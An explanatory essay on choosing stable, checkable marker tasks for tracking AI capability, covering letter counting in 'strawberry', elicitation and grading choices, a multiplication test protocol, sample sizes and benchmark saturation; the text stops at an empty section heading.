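# Choosing stable, checkable tasks to track changes in AI capability

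## What does a change on a marker task tell us?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Companies release new models every few months, and people often judge whether the new ones can do more than the old ones by using a single task they understand, such as counting the letters in a word, fixing a known software bug, or playing an unfamiliar puzzle game. A *marker* is a task like these that someone picks in advance, so that a change in results on it counts as evidence of a change in AI capability. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people run on many models to compare them. A single benchmark question can serve as a marker if someone says beforehand that they will track it.

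*Capability* is what a model can do under some reasonable way of asking and equipping it. *Performance* is what a model did in one particular test, under that test's conditions. We can't observe capability directly, so anyone who says that AI "can now do" something is inferring capability from performance.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

The most famous marker is the question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The answer is three, but in 2024 most models answered two, and *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) already listed the question among the classic ways to trick a model.

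A program called a tokeniser cuts text into *tokens*, chunks that are usually a few characters long, and replaces each with a number, so a language model receives these numbers rather than individual letters. (Feeding in single letters would work too, but the model would then need many more predictions to write the same sentence.) *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, receives "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry". The number for "berry" doesn't show that the chunk has two r's, so the model has to learn that during training and then add up the r's across chunks. It also has to learn the spelling many times over, because a capital letter, a leading space or a bracket changes where the cuts fall. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists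 a handful of such variants of "strawberry", with 22 different tokens among them.

Tokens are the usual explanation for the failure, but researchers disagree about how much of it they explain. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, made the tokeniser split words into single letters, and accuracy did not improve. Across eight models and 10,000 words, Fu and colleagues found that errors correlated much more strongly with repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). But when Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, asked models for the length of a word, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six tokens or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, which may account for some of that drop. Their stronger evidence for the role of tokens comes from random strings with the same spread of lengths,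 which tokenisers cut into smaller pieces. Where results for English and random strings differed significantly, the random strings were easier in 23 cases out of 25. Probably tokens hide the letters and models also find it hard to add up repeated letters, so "strawberry" is difficult for both reasons.

### Five ways to get from two to three

Suppose a chatbot answered "two" last year and answers "three" today. The obvious explanation, and sometimes the right one, is that the model got better. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, which are often billions of numbers, and a new model has new weights. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested several models on letter-counting questions with the same prompts and settings, which is about as clean as such comparisons get. GPT-3.5-turbo got 79.11% right, and the later GPT-4o got 89.45%.

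But even a real change in the weights can be narrow. Xu and Ma further trained Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on letter-counting examples. Its accuracy at counting a given letter in a word rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy at counting the number of different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. Anyone using the first task as a marker for general skill with letters would have wrongly concluded that this skill had improved.

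A result on a marker task can also change because somebody changed the question. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* describes a workaround in which the user asks the model to list the letters of "strawberry" in order, then asks how many times r appears in the list. ChatGPT, running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, then answered "3". On 500 randomly chosen words, Xu and Ma got 82.4% from GPT-4o with the plain question and close to 100% when they asked it to reason before answering. The model's weights were the same in both runs. Several paraphrases of the question brought no improvement, so the gain came from getting the model to write out intermediate steps.

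A model can also get the count right with a code tool. The question translates into one short line of Python, and if the product around the model can run that line, Python does the counting. When Xu and Ma explicitly asked coding models for Python, the code solved the counting tasks perfectly, but the same models failed when they had to answer directly.

Results can also depend on how much a model reasons before it answers. Many current models write out long working first, and whoever runs the model can often set how much. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of this type, answered "3" without any hint, after about 22 seconds. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of changing only this setting on practical tasks that depend on individual characters, such as encoding text in a cipher or converting DNA sequences. Lowering the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from high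 to low cut its exact answers on ciphers from 38% to 14%, and on biological sequences from 98% to 86%. More reasoning does not always help. In the tests by Larni and colleagues, the open model Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

Finally, the model may have memorized the answer, which spread across the web once the question became famous. The prompt Fu and colleagues used in their experiment includes "strawberry" as a worked example, with the correct count of three r's, and a model trained on pages like that can answer "3" without counting. Rabe and colleagues present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained recent models on this specific question. They also report that in November 2025 the leading chatbots got the standard question right but still made mistakes on slight variations, misspellings and a made-up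 word. Because they searched for questions the models would get wrong, their results show that such failures existed but not how common they were.

A memorised answer can also be wrong. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reproduces the working of a model that spells out "strawberry", finds r's in third, eighth and ninth place, and then writes that this must be a mistake because it remembers the word having two. Similarly, in *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a model given the misspelling "strawberrry" correctly finds four r's but then starts discussing whether the user meant "strawberry".

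### Fresh words

A test can avoid memorised answers by asking about words for which nobody has published an answer. Larni and colleagues did this with random strings, in results from October 2026. They tested eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 2 to 32 billion weights. When asked for the length of a string, with English words and random strings pooled and four worked examples in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 models scored 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% in order of size. So a mid-sized open model can now usually give the length of short words it has never seen. The models did much worse when asked to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words, where the best score was 6.75%.

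For the largest commercial models, the closest measurement comes from a related task, counting identical symbols. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models rows of identical symbols and asked how many there were. Among the models whose limit they could locate, the limit was typically around 50 symbols and at best 627. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, counted correctly up to 317 symbols apart from a few slips. Models solved the "strawberry" task long ago, but they have not solved tasks that look very similar to it.

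### The chain behind a score

The five explanations for a "three" involve different parts of the set-up. Every score depends on a chain with six links.

| Link | What it is | In the strawberry test |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training adjusts | GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o |
| Inference settings | Choices that someone makes when running the model, such as reasoning effort, token limit and sampling temperature (how much chance enters the output) | Low or high reasoning effort |
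| Prompt | The text that puts the task to the model | "How many r's?" or "Spell the word, then count" |
| Harness | The software around the model | A bare chat window, or one that can run Python |
| Task items | The actual questions | "strawberry", "strawberrry" or a random string |
| Grader | Whatever decides whether an answer passes | Accepts only "3", or "three" as well |

*Elicitation* is everything people do to get a model to show what it can do, including prompts, examples, settings, tools, repeated attempts and light extra training. One example is telling the model to spell the word first. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's measured performance and the best it could reach with better elicitation. For GPT-4o on Xu and Ma's 500 words, the gap was about 17 percentage points.

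A *harness*, sometimes called a scaffold, builds the model's input, runs its tools, keeps its memory and decides when it stops. In the strawberry case, it might be a few lines of software that detect that the model has written Python, run the code and paste the "3" back into the conversation. Agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and argues that performance should be attributed to the two together. Software for running tests is also called a harness. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, described in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), loads the questions, turns them into prompts, sends them to the model, tidies up the replies and computes the score.

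A *grader* is the rule, program or person that decides whether an answer passes. Grading can take judgement even in letter counting, because a model can express one answer in many ways. Biderman and colleagues call this the key problem in evaluating language models. Larni and colleagues required replies in a fixed machine-readable format and counted any reply their program could not read as wrong, so a model that counted correctly but formatted its reply badly would fail. They had to write an exception for one model that put its answers in bold type.

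A score therefore belongs to the whole chain:

score = f(weights, settings, prompt, harness, items, grader)

If only the model's weights changed between two scores, the difference reflects the model, apart from chance variation. If something else in the test changed too, the difference shows a change in the model only once somebody has accounted for that other change. Even small changes can affect a score. Dai and Fan state that their figures depend on the prompt, the settings and the program that reads the replies. In their tests, one leading model counted a row of a's up to 89 when the letters were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs.

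Published scores for GPT-4o show how easily a change in score can be misread. Xu and Ma reported 82.4% on letter counting in October 2024, and Uzan and Pinter reported 89.45% in August 2025. Together, these look like a seven-point improvement in the same model, but the two teams drew their words from different collections and phrased the question differently. Between those two reports, Fu and colleagues found that GPT-4o failed on 17% of words, using a grader that failed a word if the count of any letter in it was wrong. The model's weights may also have changed, because a company can alter a model behind its public interface without telling anyone, as Biderman and colleagues warn. The seven points could come from the model, the words, the wording or some mixture, and the published scores alone are not enough to tell which. Biderman and colleagues advise against copying scores from other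 papers unless the same code produced them.

Sometimes more than one thing changes between two models. On a task that required working out a final text from a log of keystrokes, Hou and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 0% and GPT-5 scored 100%. GPT-5 had new weights, but it also reasoned far more, using about 1,011 tokens on the keystroke tasks compared with GPT-4's 22 or so. The result shows that GPT-5 with this extra reasoning did something GPT-4 did not, but it would take another experiment to credit the weights alone.

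A memorised answer is stored in the model's weights, so holding the settings, prompt, harness and grader fixed cannot rule it out. If the answer changes from "two" to "three" under those conditions, someone can correctly conclude that the model changed but be wrong about what it learned. Only new items would reveal the memorisation.

### Three questions for any claimed change

Counting the r's in "strawberry" was a good marker task until about the time it became widely known. After that, a model could pass by counting the letters or by recalling the answer, and a correct answer didn't show which it had done.

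A screenshot of a chatbot answering "three" shows the answer but not most of what produced it. Anyone who cites it as evidence of improvement should be able to say which model was used, at what reasoning effort, with which tools switched on, and whether the earlier failure came from the same set-up.

The same wrong answer on a marker task can look like a curiosity or a warning, depending on who interprets it. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *Grok (mis-)counting letters again*, reported that xAI's chatbot Grok counted 4 instances of a letter in a passage from the Declaration of Independence that contains 27. The post says letter counting is not a key criterion of intelligence, though its writer was plainly unimpressed by a confident wrong answer to something any simple program gets right. Dai and Fan think counting may be a minimal test of an ability that long-running work requires,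 though they say they have not demonstrated the connection. A reader should find out who chose the interpretation in the headline, and whether they chose it before or after the result came in.

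## Which properties make a task a good marker?

Counting the r's in "strawberry" was easy to grade and anyone could run it, but once the answer became famous, a model could pass without counting. Someone choosing a marker can check for such weaknesses before any results come in. Under one published set of criteria for AI milestones, a task should be clearly defined, easy to evaluate, and relevant to something important, such as a crucial ability or an effect on the economy. It should test that thing directly, because a proxy that works for people may not work for machines. It should also have no trick that meets the wording of the task without the substance. Repeating the test for years also requires new items, scores that can still rise or fall, written test conditions, and a low cost per run.

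Few tasks have all these properties, and the easiest tasks to grade are often very different from the work people care about.

### A grader that settles the matter

A good marker task has a result that people can agree on even when they disagree about other questions in AI. For example, anyone can check whether a model gave 1,692 as the product of 47 and 36. It would be harder to agree on whether a model had written a good novel. Sales would be a poor guide, since a book by a machine might sell for its novelty, and critics appointed to judge it would have different opinions.

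Even an arithmetic task needs a written rule for scoring replies. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested how well leading models add long numbers. Their program deletes the commas from a reply, finds the run of digits closest to the correct sum, and requires an exact match. It accepts "1,234" but not "1 234", and it also accepts a reply that gives the right number and then retracts it. This last allowance is generous, but the rule is the same for every model, and a reader can work out how any reply would score.

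The answer key can also be wrong. Jason Wei writes in *Successful language model evals* that he stopped using Natural Questions, a benchmark he had used for a long time, because when GPT-4 disagreed with the key, the key was more likely to be wrong. This can happen in a multiplication test too. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) gave 67 models the same seven multiplication problems, and the first version of the test computed its key in JavaScript. Ordinary JavaScript numbers lose precision above roughly nine quadrillion, and the answer to the hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is about 122 quadrillion. No model passed that problem in May 2025, but the test may have marked a correct answer wrong.

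### Room for scores to move

A task cannot show progress if every model scores zero on it or every model scores 100%. The strawberry question was a single item with a right or wrong answer, so it could show only one change. Multiplication can show more, because longer numbers make it harder and shorter ones make it easier.

Scores in the middle of the range are also more informative than scores near the ends. One toy model places AI systems on a single scale of capability based on their benchmark results. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, determines a system's position on this scale to within about 0.75 points. A score of 95% determines it only to within about 4 points, because near the top even a large difference in ability barely changes the score.

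Questions of about equal difficulty separate models at one level very well but are no use for weaker or stronger models. A wide range of difficulty keeps the test useful for longer, but if the number of questions is fixed, there are fewer at each level and the results are noisier. A marker that should last several years needs the wide range, with enough questions at each level to make up for the noise.

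### Stand-ins and tricks

A task is a good marker of an ability only if a machine needs that ability to do it. In the early days of computing, people wanted to know whether a machine could think, but thinking is hard to score, so many asked instead when a machine would play good chess, which seemed to require reasoning. Programmers then built machines that play excellent chess by searching through possible moves and scoring positions, without anything like general reasoning. GPT-4 later passed the bar exam, which American lawyers take before they can practise. It could draw on an enormous amount of training text, and the exam booklet supplied the facts of each question. Practising law also takes memory, long stretches of reliable reasoning and a habit of sticking to known facts, which GPT-4 lacked.

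Among people, exam results correlate with broader abilities, but this need not hold for a program. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a review of 445 benchmarks, about half of which were meant to measure abstract ideas, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but did not clearly define them. Nobody can check whether a test measures reasoning unless its makers have defined reasoning.

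Fixing a reported bug in a real software project is much more closely tied to software work, because programmers do it for a living. Forecasters have often been too pessimistic about AI progress on artificial tasks, and were notoriously too optimistic about self-driving cars, a real-world task. We would expect this pattern if AI masters stand-in tasks before it gains the abilities they represent.

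A collection of markers can mislead in the same way. Suppose somebody measures robot athletics by counting the Olympic sports in which a robot matches human champions. A robot could master skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming and still be unable to play any team sport. Those four successes may reflect one ability, so it helps to choose markers for abilities that current systems lack.

A *degenerate solution* is a way to pass a task as worded without having the ability the task was meant to show. In 1984, a program called Racter became the author of a published book, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, which contains 120 pages of stories, poems and imaginary conversations. One passage describes a jackal watching a crow and asks the reader to consider whether it will eat the crow. People were interested in the book because a computer had written it. Anyone using "first published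 book by a computer" as a marker would have had to record a pass decades before a program could write a decent story.

A single fluke can satisfy any marker of the form "an AI does this for the first time." The first accepted contribution to open-source software, for example, could be a corrected spelling mistake in the documentation. A success rate over many items is safer. The success rate on multiplying large random numbers without tools is safer still, because a model has no obvious way to get a twenty-digit product right without calculating it.

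### New items, written conditions and cheap reruns

Two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs, few enough for a test to use all of them. Five-digit numbers form 8.1 billion, so a program can draw new pairs for every round, and no model will have seen more than a few of them.

Tasks drawn from real work are harder to replenish. Suppose the marker is the share of open issues in public software projects that an AI system can fix. Once AI systems can fix a certain kind of issue, people will use them to close those issues, leaving open the ones AI can't fix. The score could stay flat for years while the systems improve. Freezing a set of issues avoids this, but then their fixes can end up in training data. Freelance job markets have the same problem.

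The test conditions also need to be written down, since reasoning effort and tools affect arithmetic just as they affect letter counting. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 got 97.8% of its multiplication problems right with maximal reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it added long numbers far more reliably than any model without code, though it still made mistakes when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) states its test conditions in full. The prompt contains only the two numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign. The model always outputs its most likely next token and can write at most ten tokens, which leaves almost no room for working.

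People are more likely to repeat a test if it takes little work to run. A computer can generate, send and grade thousands of multiplication problems without supervision. A six-month software project in which an AI works alongside people would show much more about long-term memory, but nobody will run one for every new model. Wei thinks that BIG-Bench, a very large collection of tasks, was never widely adopted because it took so much work to run, although he liked what it measured.

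### What the test is for

Wei defines a successful evaluation as one that researchers trust and use in breakthrough papers. He lists seven mistakes that prevent this: too few examples, errors in the examples, too much complexity, too much work to run, a task that doesn't mean much, faulty grading, and scores that reach the ceiling too soon. He wants at least 1,000 examples and a single overall number. One of his examples of a task that doesn't mean much is closing brackets correctly. It was hard for models, and larger models did better, but a good score did not support any conclusion about intelligence.

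His list comes from experience with benchmarks, including two of his own that several AI companies have used. But it explains why researchers adopt a benchmark, and a popular benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Some of his advice, such as running the test for other people so that they come to like it, has nothing to do with validity.

In *My benchmark for large language models* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a test he built for his own use. Its nearly 100 questions come from his past conversations with chatbots, and include translating a Python function into faster C code and writing database queries from English sentences. For most questions, the grader runs the model's code and checks the output. One question asks for a C program that draws an American flag. The grader runs the program, shows the picture to a second model, and looks for "United States"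 or "USA" in that model's description.

Carlini and Wei both want tests that are easy to run and have reliable automatic grading, but they disagree about memorised answers. Wei calls contamination an increasingly important problem and likes the idea of having public and private sets of questions, because a gap between the two scores would reveal it. Carlini writes that he doesn't care whether a model memorised an answer, as long as it is right. That makes sense for his purpose, because he wants to know which model will help him tomorrow, and he says his test is not a good measure of general ability. Someone who wants to know whether a model has gained an ability does need to consider whether it memorised the answers.

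Carlini also uses no special prompts, because he doesn't use them in daily life. His scores therefore show what a model does for a person who just types a question, which may be well below what it could do with more help. Before choosing a marker, people need to decide whether they want to measure a model's usefulness to a particular person or its capability.

### Tests that pass and code that nobody merges

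In a March 2026 study, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much an easily obtained grade can differ from the usefulness of the result. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. A model receives an issue and the project's code, writes a patch, and passes if the patched code passes a set of automatic tests. METR asked whether the projects' maintainers would accept the patches.

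Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treated 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

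After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 34.9 points without it. The standard error of the adjusted gap, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, was 2.7 points. Even allowing for inconsistency in their reviews, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some broke the project's style rules, some damaged other code, and some did not fix the issue.

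METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. This probably made little difference, since a check of 27 issues found only one where a valid patch had failed. The study was also less realistic than normal code review because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks and judged old issues by current standards. The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer would read the comments and try again. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest models in the study are from late 2025.

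For tracking change, a consistent gap matters more than a small one. If maintainers were always 24 points stricter than the tests, the automatic score would still rise and fall with the quality of the patches. METR found that the automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the score based on maintainers' verdicts, which would mean that the tests exaggerate progress as well as current capability. But this result is weak because it falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance and mostly disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out.

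The test-based score is inexpensive and repeatable, but it measures something narrower than most readers suppose. The maintainers' verdict is closer to what a software project needs, but it depends on the judgement of four people, who rejected almost a third of the human patches their own projects had accepted.

### Giving up one convenience

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that the most convenient kind of reasoning test is finished. These tests were text-only and easy to grade, an expert could complete them within several hours, and experts outperformed AI on them. By May 2026 the leading models had saturated many such tests in science, maths and coding. Epoch AI proposes that new tests give up at least one of these four properties and keep as many of the others as possible.

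One option is to add pictures. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, numbered them, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first uses each part. The best models got about 40% right, while in the staff's informal trial, people seemed able to do it in under half an hour. Another is to use a much longer task, such as playing a series of *Magic: The Gathering* games in which a player can learn from one game to the next, or writing a C compiler as good as the ones programmers normally use.

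A third option is to use tasks whose outputs are hard to grade and have them graded by people who already judge such work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Epoch AI suggests trying the same with conference prizes, law reviews and short-story contests. The last option is to set problems that no human can yet solve, such as open questions in mathematics whose solutions a program can check, or tasks with no top score, such as speeding up numerical software.

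An open mathematical problem can be both important and have a solution that is easy to check, so relevance and checkability do not always conflict. Such problems are hard to find, though, and a test made of them may show no successes for a long time and then one or two, which makes it poorly suited to measuring gradual change.

### Partial credit

A marker can record only passes and failures, or it can give a graded score for partly correct work, and the choice affects whether progress looks sudden. Researchers had found tasks, including arithmetic, on which small models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. When they re-scored the arithmetic answers by closeness to the correct answer, the improvement with model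 size was much smoother.

The reason is simple multiplication of chances. Suppose a product has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is *p*¹⁰. If *p* rises from 70% to 90% to 99%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 35% to 90%. A person who looks only at full answers sees almost nothing, then a leap. (Real digit errors are not independent, so the true curve will differ.)

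Scoring by fully correct answers and scoring by correct digits can rank the same models differently. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on basic number tasks, including arithmetic, comparing numbers and converting between formats. On inputs beyond the usual length, Claude got 50.0% of answers completely right and GPT-5.4 got 40.2%. But GPT-5.4 got a larger share of digits right, 65.2% to 62.0%, because its wrong answers contained more correct digits.

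Graders can give partial credit for much less tidy work. In 2026 one researcher asked 12 models to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, a small neural network learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met. The models spanned about three years of progress, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6.

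Graded pass/fail, almost every attempt failed before GPT-5 and most succeeded from then on, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hard parts. GPT-4.1 and o3 produced code that looked mostly right but had subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned two opponents into partners. All three GPT-5.6 attempts worked. The researcher noted that in 2023 the task would have seemed impossible to grade automatically, because the attempts were too poor for a checker to tell them apart.

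This was a single task with few attempts, and the requirements don't all matter equally. Code with one wrong sign may meet 13 of the 14 requirements and still produce a worthless experiment, and a multiplication answer with nine of its ten digits correct is no use to an accountant. Pass/fail scores better show whether a model can do the job, while graded scores better show whether it is getting closer. A marker can report both, since both can come from the same answers.

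### Multiplication as a complete design

Multiplication of freshly generated numbers has nearly all the properties above, and its main weakness is relevance. A full protocol could look like this.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Items | 200 new pairs of random *n*-digit numbers for each *n* from 2 to 12; all models in a round get the same pairs |
| Prompt | "What is A × B? Write just the answer." |
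| Settings | Lowest and highest reasoning effort, with separate scores; a fixed token limit; one attempt per pair |
| Harness | No code, calculator or web search |
| Grader | Delete commas and spaces, take the last number in the reply, require an exact match; also record the share of correct digits |
| Answer key | Software that handles whole numbers of any size exactly |

The prompt adapts the one Bie and colleagues used for addition. The tester should use an interface that lets them control the tools, because a chat app might run code without making it obvious. If the longest numbers become easy, the tester can add longer ones without changing any other rule.

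Length works as a difficulty scale because the amount of work grows predictably. In the method children learn at school, two *n*-digit numbers require *n*² products of single digits, plus additions. Three-digit numbers need 9 such products and ten-digit numbers need 100. If a model gets each step wrong with a small probability *e*, independently of the others, and we ignore the additions, then:

chance of a correct answer = (1 − *e*)^(*n*²)

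With an error rate of 1% per step, a model would get about 78% of five-digit problems and 37% of ten-digit problems right. Its score would cross 50% at a little over eight digits. To double the length at which its score crosses 50%, for example from four digits to eight, a model would have to make only a quarter as many errors per step.

A multiplication test should use numbers of several lengths, because two models can score nearly the same at one length and very differently at another. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured difficulty as *C*, the total number of digits in both numbers multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36, *C* is 4 × 4 = 16, and for two *n*-digit numbers without zeros it is 4*n*². They then fitted a curve to each model's results. On three-digit numbers without zeros, the curves give an accuracy of about 91% for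 GPT-4o and about 99% for GPT-5.4. On four-digit numbers they give 18% and 68%, and on five-digit numbers both models are below 1%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better. It made no mistakes up to *C* = 100 (two five-digit numbers), and its accuracy began to fall only around *C* = 360 (two ten-digit numbers). It also wrote at least ten times as much as other models and took over an hour for each type of input, while they took minutes. This extra working probably explains part of its lead.

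Other results from 2026 vary widely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, smaller ones collapsed at four digits, and all failed at fifteen. In June 2026, sanand0 reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven products right in all five tries, including the nine-digit one, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10 of 35 answers right. But these seven products had been public since the previous year, and the hardest uses the digits 1 to 9 in order, so the answer might have been in a model's training data. We also can't tell from a perfect score at what length these three models would start to fail.

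In the most recent multiplication results, Bolton and colleagues tested small open models that had to answer without any working. On 16,991 problems, Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right and the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B got 60.8%. More than half of the problems used numbers of one or two digits, so the overall score mostly reflects short multiplications. An exact-match score also leaves out patterns in the errors. The larger model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, and its wrong tens digits had the same parity as the correct digit 92.7% of the time.

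Difficulty does not always rise smoothly with length. In addition tests by Bie and colleagues, GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because its tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits. Testers should compare models over several consecutive lengths so that a quirk like this doesn't determine the result.

An improvement on this marker would show that a model can carry out a longer exact procedure under the stated conditions, but not that it is better at mathematics in general. In Ni's tests, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning scored 92.5% on basic number tasks of normal length, the highest of the tested models. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems with changed numbers, it scored 26.4%, while GPT-5.4 scored 96.8%.

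### How many problems are enough?

Two models with exactly the same ability will usually get different scores, because each gets lucky on some items. If a model's true success rate is *p* and it answers *n* independent items, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the difference between two models with similar rates, each tested on its own *n* items, it is:

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

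A difference between two models' scores usually counts as statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance alone about one time in twenty. Near 50% accuracy with 200 items per model, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so the threshold is about 10 points. With 15 items per model, the threshold is about 36 points. If one model solves 7 of 15 problems and the next solves 12, the rise from 47% to 80% is below that threshold and could be due to chance.

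| Items per model | Smallest observed difference that clears the threshold | True difference the test would catch four times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 36 points | about 50 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 6 points |

The last column matters when planning a test. If one model is truly 10 points better than another and each answers 200 items, the observed gap will exceed the threshold only about half the time, since luck is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. Carlini's test, with nearly 100 questions, can reliably detect only large differences between models, while Wei's 1,000 examples lower the threshold to about 4 points. Only 16% of the studies in the Oxford Internet Institute's review used statistical methods to compare models.

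Adding new questions helps more than repeating the same ones. Five tries at each of seven multiplication problems give 35 answers, but a model that has memorised one of the products will probably get it right all five times. It also helps to give both models the same new problems, so that neither gets an easier set. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the problems, and they agree on the rest, using 200 shared problems instead of separate sets of 200 lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 10 percentage points to about 6.

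Testing many lengths also raises the risk of a false positive. With 11 lengths and a 5% significance threshold at each, two equally good models have about a 43% chance of showing a "significant" difference at one or more lengths. The tester should decide beforehand which comparison counts, such as the length at which each model's fitted curve crosses 50%.

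## How does a marker stop working although the task stays the same?

A multiplication test can use new numbers in every round and longer ones when the short ones get easy, but most markers have fixed items. Over a few years, the same score on those items can come to mean something different, even though the wording and scoring rule haven't changed. The best models may reach the top of the scale, or the questions and answers may get into training data. Faults in the grader that hardly mattered when models were weak may start to decide the scores. Developers may also train for a task once it becomes famous.

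### Running out of room

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, went from hard to saturated in about four years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. Models can't get much higher by answering correctly, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The highest score a model can legitimately earn on a test can therefore be well below 100%, and often nobody knows what it is until models reach it.

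Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks, most of which appear in the reports of large AI companies. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the test seems to allow. Their index compares the gap between the best model's score (*s*₁) and the fifth-best model's score (*s*₅) with the standard error of that gap:

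saturation index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / standard error

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high or very high saturation.

That "nearly half" depends partly on how the researchers set up the index. To stop test size from dominating the result, they calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of items. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-item test and the fifth-best scores 85%, the index is about 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, it would be about 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues also use the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test can get a high index even when the top five models all score 40%. They acknowledge this and say such a test may become informative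 again when a new kind of model arrives.

The study also looked at what makes benchmarks last. Hiding the test questions made no detectable difference, though only 8 of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to rule out a modest benefit. Models can still get better at a task even if secrecy keeps the answers out of their training data. Benchmarks put together by experts took longer to saturate than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, so age may explain some of the difference. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for saturation includes the number of items.

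Saturation can also show up as an imprecise estimate, without scores clustering near the top. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human programmer. When a model starts solving the longest tasks in the collection, METR has few tasks left that could show where its limit is. Lee reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long each task takes, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

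### Two audits of a coding benchmark

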